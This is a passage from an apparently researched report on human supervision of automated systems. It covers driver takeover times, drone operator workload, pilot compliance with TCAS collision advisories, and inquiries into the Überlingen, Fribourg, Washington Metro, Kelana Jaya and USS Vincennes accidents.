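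A numerical example helps explain the habit. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals, of which 980 are correct. An operator who checks them all catches 90% of the errors but mistakenly rejects 3% of the correct proposals. That stops 18 errors and turns down about 29 good proposals. Most of the operator's objections are therefore wrong, and colleagues will probably notice. If each error would mean shooting down a friendly aircraft, stopping 18 may easily justify 29 mistaken refusals, unless the refusals let enemy missiles through. But an operator who sees only correct proposals, as is usual, has little reminder that the refusals can be justified.

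Trust also depends on what people have used before and on how reliable the system is. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system tended to extend their trust to other systems, which might be less capable. In multi-drone experiments by Ruff and colleagues (2002), operators of less reliable systems lost trust as the number of drones rose, although taking an active part in planning and carrying out decisions helped.

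Soldiers who work with automated weapons consider an incomplete understanding of the system a more serious problem than automation bias. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves et al., 2019) reports interviews with 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, who ranked eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission. The worst problem received eight points. Incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged 3.0 and came second from last. The interviewees with the deepest technical knowledge worried more about automation bias, but the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

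These rankings record opinions, and people who accept a machine's output without checking it may not know that they do so. The soldiers' main worry is also closely connected to automation bias, because an operator who does not know when Patriot tends to misidentify aircraft has no particular reason to question one identification more than another.

### Taking back the wheel

An automated car that reaches the limits of its abilities asks the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies supplied 520 average times, mostly one for each experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72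 seconds.

Some of this spread reflects choice. In the slowest condition drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers generally take longer when they have longer, and use the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. To find out what else changes the takeover time, they compared conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
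|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Reading or watching something, hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

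*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays drivers far more than watching a fixed screen does, probably because they must put it down and move their hands to the wheel. Age had no consistent effect, even though reactions slow as people get older. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by being more cautious.

The average takeover time is the wrong measure of safety because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, warns that takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment it lists, young drivers with no other task took an average of 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over. With that limit, the average driver would have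 almost 3.5 seconds to spare, but about one in 90 would still be too late if takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits reaction times. A symmetrical bell curve with the same average and spread would predict only one in 680.

The true tail of takeover times may be even longer, because some drivers in these experiments never reacted and the reported averages leave them out. Zhang and colleagues accept that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and say that their figures cannot show how much time is safe. Several studies also found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

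The time limits researchers have proposed range from five to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers tested different situations and had different aims. Older participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. However, Liang and colleagues point out that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They recommend adapting the limit to the driver and the situation, because a fixed limit will be too short for some drivers and unnecessarily long for others.

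These averages are all too long for the truck platoon described earlier, in which a driver 10 metres behind another truck at 90 km/h had 0.4 seconds to brake. At that speed, a truck would travel about 17 metres in 0.69 seconds, the average in the fastest condition, and 56 metres in 2.25 seconds, the average in the most urgent situations. The experiments therefore support the prediction that a driver cannot do the emergency braking in a close platoon.

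These studies also weaken the case for a 35-metre gap as a precaution. At 90 km/h, a truck covers that gap in 1.4 seconds, and many people who have handed over the driving would need longer to respond. Most participants drove simulated cars, so the exact figures for truck drivers may differ.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time, either with sensors that look further ahead or by letting vehicles warn one another. Platoons already use radio links between vehicles to drive closer together, which saves fuel. They could instead use the earlier warning to give drivers extra seconds, but they would save less fuel.

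### One operator, several vehicles

Drone operators have a different difficulty, because several machines may need their attention at once. In the simulator studies that *Automation Architecture* compares, an autopilot always kept the vehicles flying. The studies differed in who chose the routes and who decided what to attack or observe.

| Task in the simulator | Choosing routes | Mission decisions | Most vehicles per operator |
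|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with help on routes | Machine proposes, operator approves | Operator | 2 |
| Drones in Ruff and colleagues' experiments | Machine proposes, operator approves or can veto | Machine proposes, operator approves | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Machine proposes, operator approves | Machine offers options or one proposal | 5 |
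| Munitions that search for targets as a group | Machine alone | Operator approves or can veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Machine alone | Machine proposes, operator approves | 12 |

Operators supervised the most machines in the studies where the machines chose their own routes. The Tomahawk operators still approved mission decisions, so people can sometimes supervise many machines while still making the most important choices. But cruise missiles fly fast and do not return, which leaves little time or fuel for changes. Operators could therefore supervise more missiles partly because they had fewer chances to intervene.

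The group of munitions is the closest of these examples to cooperative automation. The operator set goals, and the munitions were to decide among themselves which should find and attack each target. Lewis and colleagues (2006) argued that one person could handle eight munitions in this way. Delegating to a group does seem to reduce workload, since the operator no longer has to coordinate its members. However, the estimate assumed that the machines would coordinate correctly, which they could not yet do outside the simulator, so it does not show whether the operator would notice if they chose the wrong target.

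Cummings, Nehme and Crandall (2007) combined experiments with a computer model that added up the costs of fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. Performance was best with two to four combat drones and became significantly worse beyond about five. Operators with little to do performed well with any decision aid, but busy operators performed worse. Dixon and colleagues found that even perfectly reliable automation could not prevent this decline as workload rose.

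Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether operators should approve each action or only have a veto. Ruff and colleagues found that operators supervising up to four drones had better awareness of the situation, scored better and trusted the system more when they approved each action. In a 2006 experiment on scheduling drone missions, Cummings and Mitchell found that a veto could improve performance. Workload may explain the difference. Approving each action keeps the operator informed but adds a task for every decision, so its advantages may disappear when there are many decisions. This would fit the idea that a middle level of automation is sometimes best, but it does not identify that level.

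### Pilots and collision advisories

Experiments with TCAS test more directly how people deal with linked machines. Pritchett and Fleming (2013, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*) put airline pilots in a simulator with a fully working TCAS. An air traffic controller directed them through a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth, and the experimenters urged them to use their best judgement when a conflict arose.

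The pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, and on average they complied for 96.6% of the time that an advisory lasted. Pritchett and Fleming describe compliance as low despite the second figure. If both figures cover the same runs, pilots who did not comply fully still complied for about 89% of the time on average. Many of the failures were probably partial, such as a late start or an early levelling-off. But the 89% average could also include a few runs in which the pilot ignored the advisory altogether, and these would be the most dangerous.

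Part of the explanation is that TCAS is difficult to understand from the cockpit. *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display* (Cleveland, 2013) explains that the display emphasises how far away other aircraft are. TCAS alerts also depend on how quickly those aircraft are approaching and how close they will come. Alerts are issued earlier at high altitude than at low, so pilots used to one altitude may find the system's behaviour strange at another. One pilot complained in a safety report about "descending into an airplane that is clearly descending".

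Displaying more of a machine's reasoning seems to help people in some cases, but designers cannot assume that it will. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, found that people in simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways agreed with collision alerts significantly more often when the display matched the logic behind the alerts. But in the 2013 experiments, changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

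Training was more successful. Fleming and Pritchett (2015), in *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*, note that ordinary courses usually present advisories as isolated events. Their programme had pilots practise with simulated traffic and a controller whose instructions could conflict with TCAS. In an evaluation with 34 pilots, the training increased compliance with TCAS when the information conflicted. Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013) report in *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS* that it also made pilots less likely to overreact. They note that violent manoeuvres have injured passengers and crew. These results support Hawley and colleagues' suspicion that poor preparation causes some of the failures that people blame on human limits.

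Engineers have also tried to solve the problem by letting the autopilot carry out the advisory. Pritchett (2014) reports in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* that pilots allowed this in 83% of runs. Those who disconnected the function had generally received confusing guidance from TCAS and conflicting instructions from the controller. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) concludes that automatic execution appeared to improve compliance overall, but pilots switched it off in some of the same situations in which they had previously not complied by hand.

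Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic execution increased the number of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance in crossing climbs, in which an aircraft climbs through the altitude of the aircraft it is trying to avoid. This manoeuvre can easily look like a mistake, which makes the instruction hard to accept.

It also left pilots with more to sort out afterwards. The manoeuvre effectively erased the speed and altitude targets the controller had given, and pilots had trouble remembering them and their earlier autopilot settings. Bainbridge had predicted that a person who takes over from a machine would lack information about the current situation. Here pilots lacked that information even though the machine had worked as intended and the emergency was over.

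The pilots questioned the machine, which does not fit a simple account of automation bias. Unlike Dunlap's drone operators, who had to rely mostly on the machine's own proposals, they could compare TCAS advisories with the controller's instructions and sometimes with the view outside. Questioning the machine is one of the things Bode and Watts ask operators to do, but a pilot who questions a correct advisory may undo the coordination between the two aircraft. For linked machines, more scrutiny helps only if the supervisor has better information than the machines or enough time to get it.

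### What laboratories leave out

Laboratory sessions are short. The online vigilance experiments compared the first and last four minutes of a single task, whereas a control room shift lasts for hours and the same people return the next day. Participants also expect something to happen. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed tested the same people under more than one condition. A driver whose car has run without trouble for a year will probably respond more slowly than the averages suggest.

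The lack of danger in a simulator could make people slower or faster than on a real road. Liang and colleagues calculate that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over in 1,143 cases that four car manufacturers reported, compared with 2.72 seconds in a body of research in which only five studies used real cars. The manufacturers' drivers may have been watching more carefully or faced simpler situations. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators can reliably show whether something makes drivers faster or slower, even if the exact times are wrong.

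Pilots, by contrast, seem to comply with advisories more often in simulators than in practice. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites radar data in which US pilots complied with only 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories. The two kinds of study define compliance differently, but the simulator pilots may have complied more often because they knew that researchers were watching.

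An afternoon in a simulator is also too short to show whether operators lose their skills over years of monitoring automation, as Bainbridge argued they do. In most of the multi-vehicle studies, one operator supervised identical vehicles, although real operators work in teams and may have to supervise several types.

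## Accident inquiries in air and rail transport

In simulators, airline pilots often failed to follow TCAS collision-avoidance advisories in full when a controller told them something different. In July 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner over southern Germany received conflicting instructions of this kind and followed the controller. Their aircraft collided with another, and 71 people died. Inquiries into that collision, a Swiss near miss and three metro accidents show how much the supervisors knew and how long they had to decide whether to overrule the automation, which only some of them should have done.

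### How TCAS works

TCAS does not rely on ground equipment, so it can still prevent a collision after a controller has made a mistake. The German inquiry into the 2002 collision, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), explains how the system works. Above 20,000 feet, the sequence is as follows:

1. The TCAS unit sends out a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The unit works out each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and its direction from a directional antenna.
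2. Every second, the unit recalculates how soon each aircraft will be at its closest and how much height will separate the two.
3. If the aircraft are going to pass too close and 48 seconds remain, the crew hear a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic"). They should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre yet.
4. At 35 seconds, the units in the two aircraft issue their opposite resolution advisories almost simultaneously.
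5. The pilot switches off the autopilot and starts the manoeuvre within five seconds, aiming for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.
6. If this is not enough, the unit can ask for 2,500 feet per minute. Version 7, which both aircraft carried in 2002, can also reverse the advisories. The crew hear "clear of conflict" once the danger has passed.

An aircraft climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute moves 25 feet every second. A pilot who reacts after five seconds has 30 seconds left and, allowing for a gradual start, moves about 700 feet. Two aircraft that began at the same height pass about 1,400 feet apart if both pilots comply, and still pass about 700 feet apart if one complies and the other stays level. The danger comes when a pilot moves in the opposite direction to the advisory.

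In 2002, controllers' displays did not show these advisories, so controllers learned of one only when a crew reported it by radio. Pilots avoiding a collision have more urgent tasks than making that report.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The Russian airliner, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for this airspace.

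Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest, as was usual when traffic was light. The other was working at two desks with two radar screens and two radio frequencies. Technicians were changing the control centre's systems, so the radar was running in a reduced mode without the on-screen alert that warns of aircraft coming too close. The controller did not know the alert was missing. According to the BFU, the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision.

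The controller was focused on a delayed Airbus approaching nearby Friedrichshafen airport. He tried several times to telephone the airport, but the technicians had switched off the main telephone system and the backup had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alert worked, saw the conflict at 21:33:24 UTC, about two minutes before the collision. They tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

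To keep the aircraft the required distance apart, the Zurich controller had to give the Tupolev the order to descend no later than 21:33:49. He did not notice the conflict until a minute after that.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
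| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's pilot begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
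| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the advisories began, because the copilot had just left to use the lavatory. He started to descend within about two seconds, and the aircraft reached the required descent rate after 12 seconds. He could not report the descent immediately because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency.

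The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute before the first advisory. When TCAS issued the instruction to climb, a copilot who had no duties on this flight pointed it out. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked whether they should descend, but the controller interrupted the discussion with a second order. The copilot mentioned the climb instruction again eight seconds before the collision, and nobody acted on it.

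The controller then made things worse by telling the crew that the Boeing was to their right at 36,000 feet. It was to their left and already descending. The instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky. Even a crew looking in the right direction could not have reliably judged the Boeing's height or path on a dark night, with the two aircraft closing at about 365 metres per second.

The controller saw that the Tupolev had begun to descend, considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned level, which was within the normal tolerance, and the Boeing's descent did not become obvious until 21:35:24. A spoken alert sounded once in the control room at 21:35:00, but nobody noticed it. The Boeing's radio report was the controller's last chance to learn of the advisory,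 but the Airbus called on the other frequency at the same time.

Either the TCAS advisories or the controller's order would probably have worked on its own. Simulations showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's order, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that had stayed level.

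TCAS could not correct the situation by reversing its advisories. Its designers wanted to prevent frequent changes of direction, so they allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at nearly the same rate and remained less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS kept advising the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend faster.

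### What the investigators blamed

The BFU found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the advisory. It also blamed the managers of the Swiss air navigation company, who had not ensured continuous staffing at night and had for years tolerated one controller working while the other rested.

Incomplete and partly contradictory rules for TCAS were another cause. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international flying rules, warned pilots against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but the warning was in an annex that dealt mainly with technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which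 a pilot could take to mean that the controller has priority.

The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the main means of avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The crew had received TCAS training, but none of it in a simulator, and neither pilot had followed a real resolution advisory before. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. The instructor had seconds to choose between following an unfamiliar system and obeying a controller whose order had come first and sounded urgent. The BFU considered the crew's manoeuvre a cause of the accident but found it understandable that the decision seemed correct to him.

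Three of the countries involved disagreed with parts of these findings. Their statements appear in the report's appendices, which begin with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Russia argued that the Tupolev could not follow the advisory because it was already at 35,500 feet when the controller reported traffic above it. The TCAS recording gives this argument little support, because the aircraft was still at about 36,000 feet when TCAS instructed it to climb, and it took nearly 20 seconds to descend to 35,500. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller's orders to the Tupolev and could have avoided the collision. In principle the crew could have worked out that both aircraft were descending, but they would have had to question a TCAS instruction within seconds, while one of the two pilots was returning to his seat.

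Switzerland wanted to add a third immediate cause, because the Tupolev had descended through its assigned level of 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet per minute. However, the collision happened only 110 feet below that level, so levelling off there would have left very little room between the aircraft. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, thought the conclusions focused too much on individuals and too little on the conditions they worked in.

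Bahrain's argument is strongest about the control room. The Swiss company's rules for working alone, which the appendices reproduce, required the radar and communication systems to be working properly and the on-screen alert to be available. The managers had therefore recognised that a lone controller needed these safeguards, but nobody checked whether the technical work would remove them, and neither condition was met that night.

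EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, commissioned a review of the inquiry. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), Chris Johnson compared the 19 recommendations with the causes the BFU had listed. Most matched, but two, on planning maintenance work and on backup telephones, did not correspond to any listed cause. Johnson argued that the German report gave little insight into how a control centre should assess the risks before maintenance work begins. He also found that the Swiss organisations had missed opportunities to learn from two earlier near misses with similar features.

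The accident matters for human control because the controller was formally in charge throughout. He had the authority to move either aircraft and used it, but he lacked a second controller, a working alert, a telephone and any indication of the TCAS instructions the crews had received. Other people had removed or failed to provide each of these before the emergency began.

### The rule that followed

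On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey resolution advisories even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after them. The only exception was when complying would be too dangerous. In a bulletin of October 2004, EUROCONTROL told pilots to follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

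The argument for this rule is that nobody has better information than TCAS in the last 35 seconds. The controller's radar is too slow, and the pilot usually cannot judge the other aircraft's path by eye. The BFU wrote that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". A pilot who checks the advisory may use up the time needed for the manoeuvre. Under the rule, pilots therefore give up most of the scrutiny that Bode and Watts expect of weapon operators.

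A rule for pilots does not stop a controller from giving a conflicting order, so in 2004 the BFU also recommended that ICAO develop a way to send advisories automatically to controllers. It asked Russia to use simulators or interactive computer programs to train crews for advisories.

### Fribourg, 10 June 2011

Nine years after the Überlingen collision, a conflict between two aircraft in Swiss airspace tested the rule. A Germanwings Airbus A319 was descending towards Stuttgart while a Hahn Air business jet was climbing out of Zurich on a nearly opposite course. According to the Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165*, a controller in Geneva entered 28,000 feet into the computer as the Airbus's new level but said 25,000 feet on the radio. The crew set 25,000 feet as instructed and reported it to the next controller, in Zurich. None of the five controllers involved noticed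 the difference.

The Airbus's transponder was sending the selected altitude to the ground, but the controllers' systems could not use it. If they had compared it with the altitude in the computer, they would have raised an alarm more than three minutes before the near miss. Instead, the computer showed a plan in which the aircraft stayed safely apart.

At 08:36:57 UTC, TCAS told the Airbus's crew to continue descending. Two seconds later, it told the business jet's crew to climb through the Airbus's altitude, the kind of crossing climb that had given pilots particular trouble in the simulator experiments. The business jet's crew initially complied.

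The Geneva controller handling the business jet could not see the Airbus on his screen until the ground-based conflict alert went off, because nobody had expected it to enter his sector. The Airbus was still above the business jet, so he ordered the jet to descend immediately. As at Überlingen, the order would have been reasonable if TCAS had not already told the two crews to do something else.

The business jet's crew acknowledged the order and began to descend at 08:37:13, although their display and the TCAS advisory still required a climb. The controller then told them to turn right. Seconds later he realised that TCAS was probably active and told them to follow it, but by then the aircraft had almost reached their closest point. Radar showed them about 1.1 kilometres apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically. The required separation was 9.3 kilometres or 1,000 feet.

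The Swiss Accident Investigation Board says that the crew flew against the advisory for 25 seconds, counting from the controller's order. Counting from the start of the descent gives 18 seconds. TCAS did reverse its advisories this time, but only at about the moment the aircraft passed each other.

Both pilots probably knew the rule that a TCAS advisory has priority over the controller. They were qualified captains and managers at Hahn Air, and their responsibilities included the company's operations manual, which covered Überlingen and reproduced the rule. Both had also practised a TCAS scenario in a simulator twice in 2009 and had further TCAS training about two months before the incident. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board nevertheless concluded that they were not sufficiently familiar with TCAS and that their training had been ineffective.

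That conclusion is partly inferred from the outcome, and there may be another explanation. At Überlingen, the controller's order came first and the crew continued with what they were already doing. At Fribourg, the crew were following TCAS until a controller urgently told them twice in one message to descend immediately. Pilots spend their careers obeying controllers and very rarely receive a resolution advisory. A few simulator sessions may not overcome this habit, especially if the simulated controller does not contradict TCAS. Fleming and Pritchett's training, which included such contradictions, increased compliance.

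The two crews also differed in what they told the controllers. The Airbus's crew reported their advisory after 15 seconds, and the Zurich controller stopped giving them instructions. The business jet's crew never mentioned theirs, even when they read back the orders to descend and turn. They said the frequency had been too busy for them to report the approaching Airbus before the advisory. The investigators found it had been occupied for less than half of the two minutes before the near miss.

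The ground stations had received data about the business jet's advisory by automatic link, and the investigators later used the recording, but the controller on duty could only guess that the advisory existed. The new rule settled which instruction a pilot should follow, but the controller still lacked the information needed to avoid issuing a conflicting one. This was a single near miss, so it cannot show how common such conflicts are.

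### Shady Grove, 1996

Metro accidents can raise the opposite problem, in which people on the spot have good reason to distrust the machine but are not allowed to intervene. On the night of 6 January 1996, as a blizzard reached Washington, an automatically driven metro train slid past the platform at Shady Grove, the last station on the Red Line, and struck an empty train parked beyond the station, killing the operator.

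Late in 1995, the transit authority had made automatic driving standard in all weather, partly because hard braking by operators was wearing flat spots into the wheels. The automatic system relied on more grip than the snow-covered rails provided. An operator driving by hand could have approached the station more slowly and braked earlier.

The controllers kept to the rule even though trains had already overshot platforms in the snow that evening. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the authority's management and board of directors for adopting automatic driving without fully understanding its limits, not allowing control room staff to use their own judgement, and not effectively prohibiting the parking of trains on the same track as arriving ones.

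The controllers had minutes or hours to act and needed no special skill to see that trains were sliding. One person in the cab and others in the control room were nominally supervising the train, but a manager had decided weeks earlier, without knowing what the weather would be, that none of them should intervene.

### Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The control system detected trains through electrical circuits in the track and used this to send speed commands to the trains behind. A faulty circuit failed to detect the stationary train, so the system treated the track as clear and sent the following train a command to travel at 55 miles per hour.

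The operator applied the emergency brake after the stationary train came into view, but was already too close to stop in time. At 55 miles per hour, a train covers almost 25 metres per second. If its emergency brake slows it by 1.3 metres per second every second, it needs about 230 metres to stop, plus 25 metres for each second the operator takes to react. The operator had no reason to brake before the other train was visible, because the automatic system was behaving just as it would on an empty track.

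Other staff had much longer, because the circuit had been failing to detect trains since maintenance work five days earlier. The control centre's computer could produce an alarm when a train seemed to disappear. But it produced thousands of track circuit alarms every week, nearly all of them about faults that did not endanger anyone, and staff had learned to disregard them. An alarm gives a supervisor little information if, for example, only one in 5,000 indicates a lost train.

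The NTSB traced the accident to the failed circuit and to the transit authority's failure to use an improved test throughout the network. Engineers had developed the test after trains nearly collided near Rosslyn station in 2005, when another circuit failed to detect a train. A routine test after the maintenance work could have found the fault before the control centre or the operator had to deal with it.

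### Kelana Jaya, 2021

Trains on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line normally run without drivers. On 24 May 2021, an employee was manually driving an empty train that had developed a fault. It collided head-on in a tunnel with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers, seriously injuring dozens of them. The Malaysian transport ministry's inquiry blamed the driver, who had set off in the wrong direction.

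In this case, human control created the danger. On an ordinary day, the line's computers track where each train is and which way it may go. When staff drive a faulty train manually, the driver and the control room staff have to establish both by talking to each other. They must get this right even though they rarely do it and other trains may still be running automatically.

This fits Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with the difficult cases and little practice. However, the collision alone does not show that lack of practice caused the mistake, because a driver who moved trains by hand every day could also choose the wrong direction after a misunderstanding. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need to know how often the driver had done such work and whether more experienced staff made similar mistakes. Either way, a second person could have confirmed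 the direction before the train moved, and the company could have stopped nearby automatic trains until the faulty one was out of the way.

### When a person should be able to overrule the machine

Investigators drew nearly opposite lessons from Überlingen and Shady Grove. They wanted pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's order after Überlingen, but criticised managers after Shady Grove for preventing staff from overriding automatic train control. The lessons differ because of what the people involved knew and how long they had to act. Metro staff knew that the rails were slippery, which the automatic system did not take into account, and they could slow the trains safely. The Tupolev's crew had less information than the two TCAS units about where both aircraft were going, and had about half a minute to act.

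| Accident | Why supervision failed | Who could have acted earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | The controller could not see the advisories | Managers, by keeping two controllers at work during maintenance |
| Shady Grove | A rule kept trains in automatic mode | Managers and controllers, once trains began to overshoot platforms |
| Fort Totten | The operator saw the other train too late | Maintenance staff, in the five days after the circuit began to fail |
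| Kelana Jaya | The driver took a train the wrong way by hand | Control room staff, before the train moved |

An emergency brake or a right to overrule the machine would not have been enough in most of these cases. The operator at Fort Totten used the brake, and the controller at Überlingen had full authority over both aircraft, but both needed accurate information sooner. At Kelana Jaya, a person had complete control of the train and needed a check on his decision. Shady Grove was the only case where the main thing missing was permission to intervene.

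In all four cases, someone away from the controls had more time than the person who faced the emergency. This supports the view that people can supervise fast machines better by setting limits, testing equipment and planning staffing than by reacting in the last seconds. But the managers responsible for Shady Grove also set their rule in advance, and left nobody on duty with the authority to suspend it when it snowed.

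## Inquiries into air defence and missile warning

Air defence crews may kill friendly forces or civilians if they fire at the wrong track, and may let a real missile through if they hold fire. American crews fired at the wrong track over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and twice during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Officers watching for nuclear attack also received false warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but they had more time and better grounds for doubting the warnings, and nobody launched a missile.

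### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes had recorded its radar data and every button its operators pressed, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team could compare what the consoles displayed with what the crew reported. Their findings are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

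| Time (UTC) | Position of the Airbus in the Aegis data | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | They begin tracking an unidentified aircraft |
| 06:50 | About 40 miles away | An operator reports an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
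| 06:53 | 15 to 16 miles away, still climbing | Soon afterwards, a crew member reports that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 9 miles away, at 13,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The data matched an ordinary airliner. The Airbus climbed steadily, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway and transmitted a civilian identification code. Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, so the crew had to decide what the plane was.

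The crew identified the Airbus as an F-14 because of a single signal. Early in the flight, one console registered a military IFF code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The signal was real, but it came from another aircraft. The operator had set the console to pick up replies from an area around Bandar Abbas, and that area did not follow the Airbus unless he moved it by hand. Radio signals could travel unusually far in that day's weather, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis's main radar system correctly linked only the civilian code to the Airbus.

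The report of a descent is harder to explain. A petty officer who coordinated track information called out that the aircraft was losing height, although his console would have shown a steady climb. Three colleagues agreed, but the investigators could not establish whether they had reached that view independently. The large screens in front of the captain could not show current altitudes. The officer advising him on air threats had an altitude readout on his own console but passed on the report without checking it, and told the investigators that he had "no reason to doubt them".

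Fogarty's medical advisers thought that stress and fatigue had led the petty officer to perceive what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, suggests that the crew may instead have misread a falling distance as a falling altitude or looked up the wrong aircraft.

The second possibility comes from the way ships share tracks. Each aircraft needs a single track number so that every ship refers to the same aircraft. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, the Vincennes first tracked the Airbus as number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, entered it as 4131. Aegis automatically kept 4131 for the Airbus. It then matched 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked what 4474 was doing, meaning the Airbus, would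 have been told that it was descending, because the number now belonged to the Navy aircraft.

Ding presents this only as a possibility, and it doesn't fit well with the inquiry's conclusion about the petty officer's console. But it illustrates a hazard of linked computers, which can all switch to a new number while people are still using the old one. Ding points out that an alert could have told the operators about the change.

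Senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the altitude report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive. The aircraft was approaching during a gun battle, from an airfield that had military jets, and nobody had answered the ship's warnings. Under standing guidance, crews also had to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy until they could identify it. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report might have been "pivotal".

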